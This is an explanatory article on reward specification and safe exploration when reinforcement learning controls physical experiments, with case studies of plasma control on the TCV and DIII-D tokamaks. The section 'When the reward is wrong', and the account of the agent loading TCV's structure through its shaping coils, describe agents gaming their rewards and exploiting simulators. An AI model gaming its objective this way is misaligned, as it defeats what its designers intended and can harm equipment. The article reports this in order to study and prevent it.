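# Reward specification and safe exploration when reinforcement learning controls physical experiments

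## Rewards, limits and exploration on real machines

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring a high total of a numerical score, called the reward. It became widely known through programs that beat people at board games and video games. Research groups now also use it to control physical experiments, including shaping the plasma in a fusion device, steering a particle beam, holding an observatory's mirrors still and choosing chemical reactions. Researchers setting up these experiments face two problems that mostly don't arise in games. They have to express the experiment's aim as a number that a computer can calculate at every moment, and they have to protect the equipment both during training and when the trained program is in use.

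### The vocabulary, with a shower

Suppose an engineer wants a program, called the agent, to keep a shower at 38 °C. At each step, say once a second, the agent receives an observation (the reading of a thermometer in the shower head) and chooses an action (a new position for the mixer tap). After each action it receives a reward. The engineer might define the reward as minus the difference in degrees between the reading and 38, so that a reading of 38 gives a reward of 0 and a reading of 43 gives −5. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions, and training adjusts that rule. An episode is one training run, from a cold start to a time limit or an early stop.

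Hot water takes several seconds to come up the pipe, as anyone knows who has turned the tap too far and regretted it. An agent that chased only the next reward would make the same mistake, so the objective adds up rewards over the whole episode. Anzalone (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics*, writes it in the standard form:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\, r_t\right]$$

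Here π is the policy, r_t is the reward at step t, and T is the number of steps. E is the average over all the episodes the policy might produce, which vary from one shower to the next. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its weight.

Actor-critic training, a common method, uses two neural networks. The actor is the policy, and the critic learns to predict how much reward is still to come. The training algorithm makes an action more likely in similar situations if it turns out better than the critic predicted, and less likely if it turns out worse.

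### Four ways to write down a limit

Water above 45 °C scalds. The engineer can build this into the training in several ways, which protect quite different things.

The simplest is a penalty, a negative reward for an unwanted state or action: subtract 50, say, for every second above 45 °C. A penalty discourages scalding without making it impossible, because enough reward elsewhere can outweigh it. Its size is also hard to choose. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that no calculation done before training will tell a designer which penalty yields the wanted degree of safety. If it is too small the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too severe the agent may learn nothing. (A shower that stays cold never scalds anyone.)

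A termination condition ends the training episode when the thermometer passes 45 °C, and the agent forfeits any reward it would have earned in the rest of the episode. This deters scalding only if that remaining reward would have been positive. The engineer's reward is never above zero, so ending early can spare the agent further negative reward, and training can favour a policy that scalds at once to end a bad episode. To prevent this, the engineer would have to give a positive reward for being near 38 °C or attach a large penalty to ending early. The termination condition also applies only during training, so nothing stops the water in the real shower unless somebody builds in a matching protection.

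The third way takes safety out of the reward altogether. The agent receives a second number at each step, a cost c_t, which is typically 1 when it breaks the limit and 0 otherwise, and the designer sets a budget d for the expected total:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t c_t\right] \le d$$

Ray and colleagues proposed this constrained problem as the standard formulation for safe exploration. Algorithms often solve it in its Lagrangian form. Writing J_r for the expected total reward and J_c for the expected total cost, they look for

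$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \left[\, J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi) - d\bigr) \right]$$

The multiplier λ sets the penalty for each unit of cost. The algorithm raises λ while the policy's cost exceeds the limit and lets it fall towards zero while the cost is below the limit, and it keeps improving the policy under the current penalty. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning the designer sets the fine, whereas in constrained reinforcement learning the designer sets an acceptable collision rate and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets it.

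Ray and colleagues tested the Lagrangian method on 18 simulated robot navigation tasks. It reduced the safety cost above the allowed budget to under 3% of the level reached by the same training algorithm without constraints, but it also reduced the task reward to 24%. Over the whole of training, unsafe events still occurred at about a quarter of the unconstrained rate, because the robots kept colliding with things while the algorithm was learning the right penalty weight.

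A more basic difficulty is that a limit on expected trips, in which the protection system shuts the machine down, does not rule out a trip in any particular episode. Suppose the designer allows 0.01 expected trips per episode. A policy with a 1% chance of tripping the machine in each episode meets this limit exactly, but over a hundred episodes the chance of at least one trip is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. This is acceptable if a trip only means waiting twenty minutes. If a trip can destroy a magnet, a policy can meet the limit and still destroy one.

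*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) states that the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of steps spent in such states, so a limit of 0.01 expected trips per run caps the chance of a trip at 1%. But many versions of the constrained problem discount costs just as they discount rewards, and then this cap no longer holds. With γ = 0.99, a trip at step 300 counts as only 0.049, so a policy could trip the machine at that step in one run out of five and stay within the budget. A designer who cares about the chance of a trip can constrain that probability directly. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) stresses that this is not equivalent to constraining the expected cost. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) sorts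 safety into three levels, guaranteed, probable and encouraged, and puts expected-cost constraints in the lowest, alongside penalties.

The remaining option is a hard limit, a bound enforced outside the policy regardless of the action the policy outputs. One example is a mechanical stop that keeps the tap from turning past a certain point. Another is an interlock, a separate protection system that stops or restricts the machine when a signal leaves its allowed range, like those on the Injector 2 cyclotron at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland. A third is a safety filter, a program that checks each requested action against a model of the machine and replaces any unsafe action with the nearest safe one, often by solving a small optimisation problem at every step.

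Hard limits on actions are easier to build than hard limits on their results. Brunke and colleagues note that designers usually treat limits on a robot's inputs as hard and often treat limits on its state as soft. In the shower, the stop on the tap keeps the water below 45 °C on an ordinary morning, but not when somebody flushes a toilet and the cold-water pressure drops. *Reinforcement Learning in Particle Accelerators*, by Santamaria Garcia, Xu and colleagues, likewise warns that capping an accelerator's actions does not make the whole system safe when effects are delayed, coupled or partly hidden. A safety filter can do better if its model is good. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) says that hard safety requires accurate models and a tolerance for over-cautious behaviour. It recommends combining soft reward shaping during training with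 hard filters during operation, which seems sensible because the two fail for different reasons. In high-energy physics, however, Anzalone found that most groups have so far relied on penalties and conservative clipping of actions, and have made little use of formal constrained methods.

### When the reward is wrong

The numbers often don't match what the designer wants, although everything so far has assumed that they do. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a common reference in the AI safety literature, lists five practical ways in which a learning system can cause accidents. One is reward hacking, in which the agent finds an easy solution that maximises the reward as written but defeats its purpose. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess switches off its own vision. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes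 the same thing as satisfying the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, as when a robot arm flipped over a toy brick that it was supposed to stack.

Specification failure, a slightly wider term, means behaviour that satisfies the reward or limits as written but not what the designer wanted. It covers limits because they can go wrong in the same way as rewards. The shower reward could fail this way because it includes temperature but not flow. If the agent can control the flow, and a trickle is easier to hold at 38 °C than a proper stream, then a trickle is the better policy under this reward. Anzalone gives an accelerator example, in which an agent raises the share of the beam reaching the end of the machine while ignoring emittance, a measure of how spread out the beam is.

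When the real goal gives reward only at the end of an episode, designers add smaller rewards along the way to help the agent, and these can cause failures. In a boat-racing game that Krakovna and colleagues describe, an agent given extra reward for hitting green blocks learned to go in circles hitting the same blocks and never finished. Designers can avoid this by adding γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state) to each reward, where Φ is any score they assign to states. This provably leaves the best policies unchanged. Roughly, the agent loses on leaving a good state what it gained on entering it, so going in circles adds no reward.

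Krakovna and colleagues also count the training environment as part of the specification. A simulated robot meant to walk learned to hook its legs together and slide along the ground, because the simulator's physics allowed it. An agent that trains in a simulated fusion device or accelerator can in principle exploit errors in the same way, and nobody will notice until the real machine responds differently. Better algorithms make this problem worse because they find intricate loopholes that weaker ones would miss.

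A separate safety cost can help an agent avoid known harms, but not harms that no one thought of. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) overstate the benefit in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* when they write that separating safety from the objective prevents agents from exploiting the reward at the expense of harm. Ray and colleagues report the objection that somebody must write the cost function too and can get it wrong, so the constraint only moves the problem. They reply that rules about what not to do transfer between tasks better than goals do. For physical machines this is partly right, because a magnet's maximum current is the same whatever the experiment is for, and an engineer has usually written it down already.

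### Exploring without breaking anything

Safe exploration, also on the 2016 list, means trying new actions to learn while staying within stated limits. An agent has to explore because it cannot find out that an action is good without trying it or something like it. The usual methods pick some actions at random or treat untried actions as promising, and neither is designed to avoid danger. Ray and colleagues trace the problem to work before 2016, including a 2008 paper by Hans and colleagues, who called an agent safe if it never entered states that people had labelled unsafe, and a 2012 paper by Moldovan and Abbeel, who required that the agent always be able to get back to where it had been.

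Amodei and colleagues observed that real projects often avoid the problem of safe exploration by hard-coding responses to known dangers. For example, a helicopter controlled by a learned policy can have a fixed routine that overrides the policy and gains height whenever the helicopter is too close to the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. For other cases, they suggested exploring in simulation, exploring only where even the worst action does bounded harm, or letting the agent take only actions that a trusted policy could recover from.

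The method of Wendl and colleagues develops the last idea. It starts with a cautious policy, perhaps from a simulator or old data, that is known to be safe but does not perform very well. At each step on the real system, the algorithm adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of what the cautious policy would still incur after the proposed action. The learning policy acts if the sum is below the budget d; otherwise the cautious policy takes over. Between real episodes, the learning policy trains in a model fitted to the data. Episodes in the model end at the point of takeover, so training favours policies that get more reward than the cautious one without triggering a takeover. Wendl and colleagues prove that the constraint holds with high probability in every learning episode. The proof assumes that the cautious policy is safe and the model's error bars are accurate,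 and the constraint still limits only expected cost.

Mestres and colleagues instead change how training updates the policy. Each update moves as far as it can in the direction that improves the reward without leaving the safe set, and they prove that, with high probability, any violation stays within a margin that depends on the estimation errors. They trained policies in simulation and ran them on a humanoid robot and a small drone with no further training. They acknowledge that these experiments did not meet some of their theorems' assumptions. For accelerators, Santamaria Garcia and colleagues judged in 2025 that hard guarantees during exploration remained unsolved, and that training in simulation was still preferred for high-power beams.

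### What a physical experiment adds

Time on the machine is scarce. Santamaria Garcia (2026), in *RL in Particle Accelerators*, a talk for the SLAC laboratory in California, said that a loop acting one to ten times a second gets at most about a thousand control steps per day of beam time. Training in simulation takes between a hundred thousand and a hundred million steps, which at that rate would take between a hundred days and about 270 years of beam time. Small problems need far fewer steps. At FERMI, a free-electron laser in Italy, agents learned to align a laser from fewer than 1,100 data points, which Santamaria Garcia and colleagues attributed to short episodes and a handful of variables. The shortage doesn't apply to very fast loops either. One controller at the KARA accelerator in Germany acts every 2.7 microseconds, or about 370,000 times a second.

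The agent also observes only part of the machine's state. An accelerator's instruments measure beam positions and losses at certain places, but never the beam's full state. Designers often compensate by giving the policy several past observations or using a network with memory. Mistakes can also damage the machine. A superconducting magnet, for example, can tolerate only a limited rate of change in current. Anzalone argues that penalties are inadequate for such limits because a single violation may be irreversible.

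Scarcity and danger are both reasons to train in simulation, which introduces the simulation-to-hardware gap, the difference between how the training model and the real machine respond. The gap comes partly from errors in the model and partly from drift, as temperature, radiation damage and settling change the machine while the simulator stays the same. Much of it also comes from how the policy is connected to the machine. Santamaria Garcia lists wrong unit conversions, readings taken before the machine has settled, and interlocks that alter or reject actions in ways the policy doesn't account for, any of which can make a correct policy fail.

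The most common remedy is domain randomisation, which means varying the simulator's uncertain parameters during training so that the policy works across all the variations. The engineer would train the policy on thousands of simulated showers with different pipes, boilers and water pressures, hoping that the real shower falls within the range they cover. This does not protect against differences that nobody thought to vary.

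Learning can therefore happen in three places, and the ten cases below follow this order. The first is a physics simulator, where exploration breaks nothing and all the risk comes from the transfer to hardware. The second is a model fitted to past data, often a surrogate model, which is a fast neural network used in place of the machine. It can capture effects that the physicists' equations miss, but it is reliable only near conditions that earlier operators tried. The third is the machine itself, where there is no simulation-to-hardware gap but every exploratory action affects real equipment.

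## Plasma shape control on the TCV tokamak

In the first case, all the learning took place in a physics simulator. TCV is a tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber in which magnetic fields hold a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have come off its atoms. Physicists build tokamaks to fuse light nuclei and release energy. The fields have to keep the plasma off the walls, where it would lose heat and could damage the machine. A large electric current flowing through the plasma around the ring produces part of the confining field. When control fails, the plasma can disrupt, or suddenly lose its confinement, which can also damage the machine.

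TCV (Tokamak à Configuration Variable) is a research tokamak at EPFL's Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne. Its chamber is 1.5 metres high and half a metre wide, and its coils can produce plasmas of unusual shapes. Shape affects how well the plasma keeps its heat and where its hot exhaust lands. A tall plasma keeps its heat better than a round one, but it is unstable. A small drift up or down causes further drift in the same direction, and in the tallest plasma described below, the drift multiplies in under a millisecond.

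Operators usually control a tokamak by calculating coil currents beforehand and adding separate feedback loops for the plasma's position and current. They often add another loop for its shape, which needs a running estimate of the shape from magnetic measurements. Each new shape takes a lot of design work. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues from EPFL and the London AI company DeepMind replaced this arrangement with a single neural network. The network, or policy, reads 92 measurements and sets the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second. Of the measurements, 34 come from wire loops that sense magnetic flux, 38 come from probes that sense the local field, and 19 are the coil currents. The remaining one is the difference in current between the two ohmic coils, which drive the plasma current by induction. The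 policy also receives its targets, such as 32 points on the desired plasma boundary and the desired plasma current.

None of the 92 measurements gives the plasma's shape, and the policy never receives a shape error, so it must map raw magnetic signals directly to voltages. The reward can still depend on the shape because it is calculated only during training, when the simulator provides the exact location of the simulated plasma. Training in simulation therefore lets the designers reward properties that no sensor on the machine can measure in real time.

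### Why the learning happened in a simulator

According to DeepMind (2022), a TCV plasma lasts at most three seconds, and the machine then needs 15 minutes to cool and reset. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (Tracey, Michi and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by much of the same team, reports that simulating one second of plasma takes about five hours on one processor core. But a data centre can run a thousand simulations in parallel. On one task with several changes of shape, the paper's standard training took about 40 hours with a thousand copies of the simulator, which produced roughly 8,000 seconds of simulated plasma. At four one-second discharges an hour, TCV would need nearly three months of continuous operation to produce as much, and most discharges early in training would probably end badly.

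The simulator, called FGE, combines equations for the balance of forces inside the plasma, where the magnetic force has to cancel the outward pressure, with equations for the currents in the coils and the metal of the vessel. FGE does not calculate how heat and current spread through the plasma, so users have to choose values for the plasma's pressure, its electrical resistance and the peakedness of its current.

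Training used an actor-critic method. The policy had to output voltages within 50 microseconds, so it was a small network with no memory of earlier measurements. The critic was used only during training, so it could be larger and have memory. Felici (2022), in *Control of tokamak plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reports that training succeeded only when the critic had memory.

### From errors to a single number

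A plasma has to meet several targets at once. Felici lists 18 quantities that the reward can include, from the plasma current to the number of X-points. An X-point is where the plasma's boundary crosses itself. Legs of the boundary extend from there and carry exhaust to a chosen part of the wall. Physicists call a plasma with this kind of boundary "diverted" and one that rests against the wall "limited".

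The training program first turns each error into a quality between 0 and 1. The designer chooses two reference errors, called *good* and *bad*. In the version that Tracey and colleagues used, the quality is

$$q = \min\left(1,\; \frac{2}{1+19^{x}}\right), \qquad x = \frac{\text{error} - \text{good}}{\text{bad} - \text{good}}$$

An error equal to *good* gives x = 0 and a quality of 1. An error equal to *bad* gives x = 1 and a quality of 2/20, or 0.1. Errors smaller than *good* also earn 1, since the formula cuts off anything higher. (The scaling formula printed in the paper has its two ends swapped, so that anyone who copied it literally would give full marks to the bad error. The paper's text and plots make the intended version clear.)

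For the distance between the plasma's boundary and its target, the 2022 reward had *good* at 0.5 cm and *bad* at 5 cm. Tracey and colleagues compared this with a narrower reward that had *good* at 0 and *bad* at 2.5 cm. The formula gives these qualities:

| Error | Original reward (0.5 and 5 cm) | Narrow reward (0 and 2.5 cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 cm | 1 | 0.71 |
| 1 cm | 0.84 | 0.47 |
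| 2 cm | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| 5 cm | 0.10 | 0.006 |

The original reward gives the agent no incentive to reduce the error further once it is below 0.5 cm. Under the narrow reward, reducing the error from 0.5 cm to zero increases the reward by 0.29.

The program then has to combine the qualities. A plain average would let excellent control of the current make up for a badly misplaced boundary. Tracey and colleagues used a weighted average called SmoothMax, in which the weights depend on the qualities themselves:

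$$\text{SmoothMax} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, q_i\, e^{\alpha q_i}}{\sum_i w_i\, e^{\alpha q_i}}$$

The designer sets w_i, the importance of each component, and α, which controls how strongly the result depends on the worst one. At α = 0, the result is an ordinary weighted average. When α is negative, lower qualities get more weight. For example, if two equally important components have qualities of 0.9 and 0.3, and α = −5, the factor e^(αq) is 0.011 for the first and 0.223 for the second. The worse component therefore has about twenty times the weight, and the result is 0.33, compared with a plain average of 0.6. Raising the worse quality from 0.3 to 0.4 increases the result to 0.44.

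Raising the better component from 0.9 to 1 slightly lowers the result, from 0.328 to 0.321, because that component loses weight faster than it gains quality. The effect is tiny here and disappears as the worse component approaches the better one, but it shows that a reward built from sensible parts can give an agent a slightly higher score for doing one of its jobs less well. The same operation also combines the errors at the separate boundary points into one shape quality, which then enters the overall reward.

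In the 2022 experiments, Degrave and colleagues scaled the reward so that one second of perfect control earned 100.

### Rewards that are too loose or too sharp

The choice of *good* and *bad* matters mainly because training improves a policy in small steps and needs the reward to rise noticeably when the policy gets a little better. If training always found the best possible policy, the choice would matter little, except where the quality is flat. Tracey and colleagues tested the effects of different rewards in simulation, with five training runs for each version.

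The easiest task was to hold a simple limited plasma in its existing shape. With the original reward, the average shape error was 0.567 cm. That reward stops rising once the error falls slightly below this value, so one would expect the agent to end up roughly there. The narrow reward reduced the shape error to 0.201 cm without increasing the error in the plasma current.

The harder task was the snowflake, a shape with two X-points close together, which spreads the exhaust over more places on the wall. The agent had to create the X-points some distance apart and then bring them together. Tracey and colleagues narrowed the reward for the X-points' positions, and agents that trained with it from the start typically never got the second X-point into place. Their average shape error was 4.5 cm, compared with 1.1 cm under the original reward.

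The bottom of the table above suggests why, since the X-point rewards had the same two pairs of reference values. Reducing the error from 5 cm to 4 cm raises the quality by about 0.08 under the original reward but only about 0.01 under the narrow one, so an agent far from the target gets almost no signal that it is moving the right way. A strongly negative α makes this worse because the component with the lowest quality then dominates the total and hides progress on the others. The simple task did not have this problem because it started at its target.

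Training in two stages worked on the snowflake, first with the original reward until the agent could make the shape, and then with the narrow one. This cut the X-point error by 57%, from 0.669 to 0.289 cm. The extra training alone could explain some of that reduction, so Tracey and colleagues also continued training other agents with the original reward, and the error fell only to 0.541 cm. Those agents were slightly better than the two-stage agents on overall shape and plasma current, but the differences were not statistically significant.

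A gradual version of the same idea did not help. On the simple task, Tracey and colleagues tightened *bad* from 10 cm to 2.5 cm over six million training updates and ended with an error of 0.490 cm, no clear improvement on the original reward. They suspect that the critic could not learn the changing reward fast enough, because the same plasma state earned different rewards at different times. The agent also explores less later in training, so it may have been less able to adapt by the time the reward became strict. They call reward design an art, and the different results from two such similar plans seem to support that description.

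A high total score can also hide a failure. In one task, the plasma had to become taller, move, become diverted and then return to its starting shape. The agents' scores rose smoothly to about 80 out of 100 and stayed there, sometimes for days. At that stage the agents could hold and move the plasma but could not divert it, the hardest part of the task.

To get past this plateau faster, Tracey and colleagues split the task into shorter episodes, some of which started just before the difficult part. With three pieces, training reached 96 points in about 10 hours instead of 40. But because coil currents reset at the start of each piece, an agent could learn to increase them recklessly, since the episode would end before they reached their limits. To guard against this, the team had some of the simulators always run the full task. They did not see the problem in simulation, and a TCV discharge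 with a policy trained this way went as planned.

### Keeping the agent away from limits and bad physics

Felici gives three examples of conditions that ended a training episode early: a current exceeding its limit, the plasma straying too far from its target, and the simulator failing to solve its equations. Each gave the agent a large negative reward. Unlike in the shower example, the agent could never gain by ending an episode early, because every ordinary reward lay between 0 and 1 before scaling.

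However, the penalty mainly influenced actions taken shortly before it. Degrave and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 per step, and each step lasted 0.1 milliseconds. A penalty one millisecond ahead therefore kept 90% of its size, while one 100 milliseconds ahead kept less than 0.01%. This discounting suits an instability that grows in a millisecond, but it gives the agent very little reason to avoid a slow drift towards a limit that it will reach half a second later.

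Felici's third example is about the simulator rather than the plasma. Degrave and colleagues used rewards and termination conditions to keep the agent out of regions that the simulator models badly, a method they call learned-region avoidance. This stops the agent from exploiting simulator errors, but only those the team already knew about.

The clearest example concerns TCV's power supplies. When the current in a coil passes through zero and the controller commands only a small voltage, the supply can get stuck and deliver no current for a while. The team found this hard to model, so they added a reward component that penalized coil currents near zero instead of improving the simulator. A coil sometimes has to reverse its current, so the agent could not avoid zero altogether. It learned to command a high voltage at the crossing and get through quickly, which prevented sticking on the real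 machine.

Another component of the reward was added after a specification failure. TCV's two ohmic coils are meant to carry equal currents. Wang, Mele and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* that the machine's designers arranged the coils so that equal currents produce the least stray field. The first rewards did not include this requirement, and the agent tended to use some shaping coils to do the work of one ohmic coil. This controlled the plasma well but put magnetic forces on the machine's structure. Human engineers would not normally think of this, because conventional controllers keep the jobs of the shaping and ohmic coils separate. In later experiments, the team rewarded the agent for keeping the two ohmic currents close together.

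Gaps in a reward do not always cause trouble. When the team specified only a position and plasma current, the agent made the plasma round, which eliminates the vertical instability. Degrave and colleagues recommend specifying as little as possible so that the agent is free to find such solutions. The ohmic coils are a counterexample, because there the agent used its freedom at the expense of something no one had specified. Felici says that finding a good reward took some trial and error, and that one reward function eventually worked for most of the shapes.

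None of these rewards and termination conditions operates on the machine itself, where the team relies on training having made bad voltages unlikely.

### Plasmas that the simulator cannot predict

FGE needs values for the plasma's pressure, resistance and current peakedness, but nobody knows these exactly before an experiment, so Degrave and colleagues used domain randomisation. For each episode, they drew new values from ranges taken from past TCV data and kept them fixed throughout. The agent did not receive these values, because TCV's sensors do not measure them directly.

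They treated the hardware similarly. Simulated sensors had a delay and random noise, and simulated power supplies had a delay, a fixed error and another that changed from episode to episode. The team measured most of these effects on TCV. In a talk on the project, *Magnetic Control of Tokamak Plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tracey (2023) said that deployment "mostly just worked", but that it had needed, among other things, upgrades to the simulator and several rounds of reward design.

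### What happened on TCV

A conventional controller formed the plasma and held it steady, then handed all 19 coils to the learned policy at a set time, 0.087 seconds into the main demonstration. Each training episode had begun from the same kind of state, reconstructed from an earlier discharge. During training, the agent explored by adding random variation to its voltages. The team switched this off on TCV and did no further training, so no exploration took place on the machine.

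In the main demonstration, the policy raised the plasma current, made the plasma taller, moved it by 10 cm, diverted it and brought it back for a safe shutdown. The team regarded 2 cm and 5 kiloamperes (kA) as reasonable limits for the errors in shape and current. The typical (root-mean-square) errors in Degrave and colleagues' single-plasma experiments were:

| Experiment | Shape error | Plasma current error |
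|---|---|---|
| Main demonstration | 0.75 cm | 0.62 kA |
| Very tall plasma | 1.6 cm | 1.2 kA |
| Shape proposed for the ITER reactor, with extra heating | 1.4 cm | 2.6 kA |
| D-shaped plasma facing the opposite way from usual | 1.3 cm | 3.5 kA |
| Snowflake | 0.65 cm | 0.50 kA |

All of these are within the limits. The smallest shape errors are less certain, because the team reconstructed the plasma's shape afterwards from magnetic measurements, and that reconstruction typically agrees with camera images only to about 1 cm. The policies also held two separate plasmas in the chamber at once for 200 milliseconds. Degrave and colleagues think conventional methods could probably have done this too, but only with a great deal of work.

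The 2023 experiments tested whether the better scores in simulation carried over to the machine. Tracey and colleagues ran three policies on the task of holding a simple shape for one second:

| Policy | Shape error in simulation | Shape error on TCV |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier controller | 0.688 cm | 1.209 cm |
| Baseline retrained with newer software | 0.350 cm | 0.698 cm |
| Narrow reward | 0.178 cm | 0.863 cm |

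The narrow reward halved the simulated error but gave a worse result than the retrained baseline on TCV. Each TCV figure comes from a single discharge, so the ranking of these two could be chance. Tracey and colleagues suggest that the plasma's resistance in the narrow-reward discharge was near the edge of the training range, where the policy performed less well. The error started small and grew during the discharge, which fits their explanation. The narrow reward had reduced the simulated error by 0.17 cm, while the baseline's error already differed by 0.35 cm between simulation and machine. They concluded that lowering the simulated error further would help little on this task, and that the effort should go into reducing the gap between simulation and hardware.

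A policy trained with a sharper X-point reward controlled the snowflake more accurately on the machine. The error in the X-points' positions fell by a little over half, from 3.66 cm in the 2022 discharge to 1.74 cm, compared with 0.27 cm in simulation. (The paper's text gives the reduction as 59.7%, which does not match the two discharge figures.) Like the 2022 policy, the new one brought the X-points to within 6.7 cm of each other, as intended. The plasma then began to oscillate up and down, the boundary switched back and forth between the two X-points, and the plasma disrupted 0.58 seconds after the handover. One discharge cannot show whether the sharper reward made the disruption more likely. But the accuracy figure covers only the period before control was lost, so it leaves out the disruption, which was the most important result of the discharge.

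### Protection outside the policy

Degrave and colleagues state that their controllers are not guaranteed to avoid disruptions, even though training penalised the conditions that lead to them. They advise that a tokamak which cannot tolerate certain disruptions should have separate protection, such as an interlock or a simpler controller that can take over. TCV can survive experiments that a larger machine could not, so its record is weak evidence of whether such a policy would be acceptable elsewhere. Scientists outside the project raised similar doubts in the Physics World article *AI keeps fusion plasma in check*. Ghim Young-chul of the Korean university KAIST pointed out that superconducting coils respond with delays that TCV's copper coils don't have, and that tokamaks have other instabilities that a controller must handle. Teams have since tried learned controllers on other machines,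 including the DIII-D and EXL-50U tokamaks.

Wang and colleagues, who include a leading member of the 2022 team, chose a design that makes protection easier to add. Their neural network calculates the shaping-coil currents needed for a given plasma shape, rather than setting voltages. Conventional controllers then produce those currents and keep the plasma from drifting up or down. Engineers can put limits between the network and the coils, and can inspect and test those limits. The network learned by imitating an existing physics program on about 2.2 million examples rather than by reinforcement learning, and training took about six hours on one graphics processor. The method is less general because it depends on simplifying assumptions that reinforcement learning does not need. It also lacks direct feedback on shape errors, so it is less able to correct for disturbances.

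A protection system separate from the controller can itself cause a disruption. In one of Wang and colleagues' discharges, the controller detected that the ohmic coils were running out of capacity to drive the plasma current and began an early, controlled shutdown, as planned. TCV's interlock misclassified the rapid fall in current as a disruption and disabled hardware, which caused a real disruption. Wang and colleagues suggest either changing the interlock's thresholds to allow fast planned shutdowns or coordinating such manoeuvres with the protection system in advance.

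## Plasma position control on the DIII-D and EXL-50U tokamaks

A policy trained in a simulator may have to control a plasma that is hotter than the simulated ones or changes in ways they did not. This happened in two later projects, one on DIII-D, a US Department of Energy tokamak in San Diego, and the other on EXL-50U, which the Chinese energy company ENN runs near Beijing. As on TCV, training ended before the policies controlled any real coils.

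### Three distances on DIII-D

In *Advanced Magnetic Plasma Control Enabled by Reinforcement Learning*, Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) trained policies to hold a plasma in a fixed shape. The policies read raw magnetic signals and coil currents and send commands to the coils' power supplies. The reward uses three distances from the target: the average error along the plasma's boundary and the errors in the positions of its magnetic centre and X-point. It converts each distance into a quality score with the same kind of function as on TCV, then combines the scores with SmoothMax, which gives most of the weight to the worst one.

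The "good" distance is zero and the "bad" distance is 8 cm, a wider scale than either of the two the TCV team compared. An agent that is 5 cm off still gets a reward of 0.27, so it gets feedback when it improves, and the reward keeps rising until the error reaches zero.

An episode ends early if the plasma strays more than 16 cm from its target. As on TCV, the agent always loses reward by ending early, but because of discounting, this does little to deter slow drifts. Here the discount factor is 0.9 per millisecond, so a reward 50 milliseconds away keeps only about 0.5% of its value.

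### Letting the plasma cool, or holding its pressure

Pressure pushes a tokamak plasma outwards and moves its magnetic centre outwards relative to its boundary, an effect called the Shafranov shift. Coil currents that hold a cool plasma in place will therefore leave a hot one too far out. The policy has no direct measurement of pressure and has to infer the effects of pressure from the magnetic signals.

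The team tried two ways of preparing the agent for different plasma pressures. Both used NSFsim, a simulator that calculates how heat spreads through the plasma as well as the magnetic forces. In the cooling method, each episode started with random temperatures from a wider range than DIII-D normally covers. The simulation included only the heat generated by the plasma's own current, so the plasma cooled and its pressure fell during the episode, which exposed the agent to a range of pressures. In the constant-pressure method, the team took temperature and density profiles from real discharges, multiplied them by random factors of up to four, and held them fixed throughout each episode.

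A policy trained with the cooling method then controlled a discharge with more heating than its reference case. The policy kept the magnetic centre on target, but the pressure was higher and it drove about 15% less total current through the coils, so the plasma expanded and its boundary moved towards the wall.

Subbotin and colleagues trained another cooling-method policy on a reference discharge that averaged 0.9 megawatts of beam heating, and tested it with up to 7.5 megawatts. They report that the errors in shape and position stayed within 2 cm at low pressure. At high pressure, the errors grew to as much as 3 cm in shape and 8 cm in the position of the centre, the distance that the reward treats as bad. But the policy did not lose the plasma, and the shape recovered when the beams were turned off.

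Policies trained with the constant-pressure method kept the boundary error within 1.5 cm and the centre error within 1 cm, even when the heating power changed sharply or the operators injected pellets of frozen fuel. Subbotin and colleagues attribute this to how the method treats pressure. With the cooling method, the agent trained mostly on cool plasmas, because even those that started hot cooled down. With the pressure fixed, the agent had to find coil currents that would hold a hot plasma for a full second. The constant-pressure method worked better even though it was less realistic, since it switched off the cooling that NSFsim can calculate. Covering the right conditions in training seems to have mattered more here than simulating how a plasma moves between them.

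However, this comparison is confounded because the constant-pressure policies trained on a different reference discharge and on 2,230 starting states, while the two cooling-method policies used 119 and 1,898. The starting data clearly had some effect, because the cooling-method policy with a strongly heated reference had smaller centre errors at high pressure than the other cooling-method policy.

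Neither method corrected the error in the X-point's height. In the last 100 milliseconds of 11 discharges, one constant-pressure policy usually kept the average boundary error below 1.2 cm, but the X-point was up to 4 cm too high or too low. The reward already gave extra weight to whichever error was worst, so a stricter reward would probably not have helped. Subbotin and colleagues attribute the error to the plasma model. The X-point's height depends on the current near the plasma's edge, which the training did not control, so an agent that puts the simulated X-point in the right place can still misplace the real one.

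### Handing over in stages

The DIII-D team trained its policies to take over a plasma that was already close to its target shape. Conventional controllers therefore handled the start of each discharge, when the plasma forms and its current rises.

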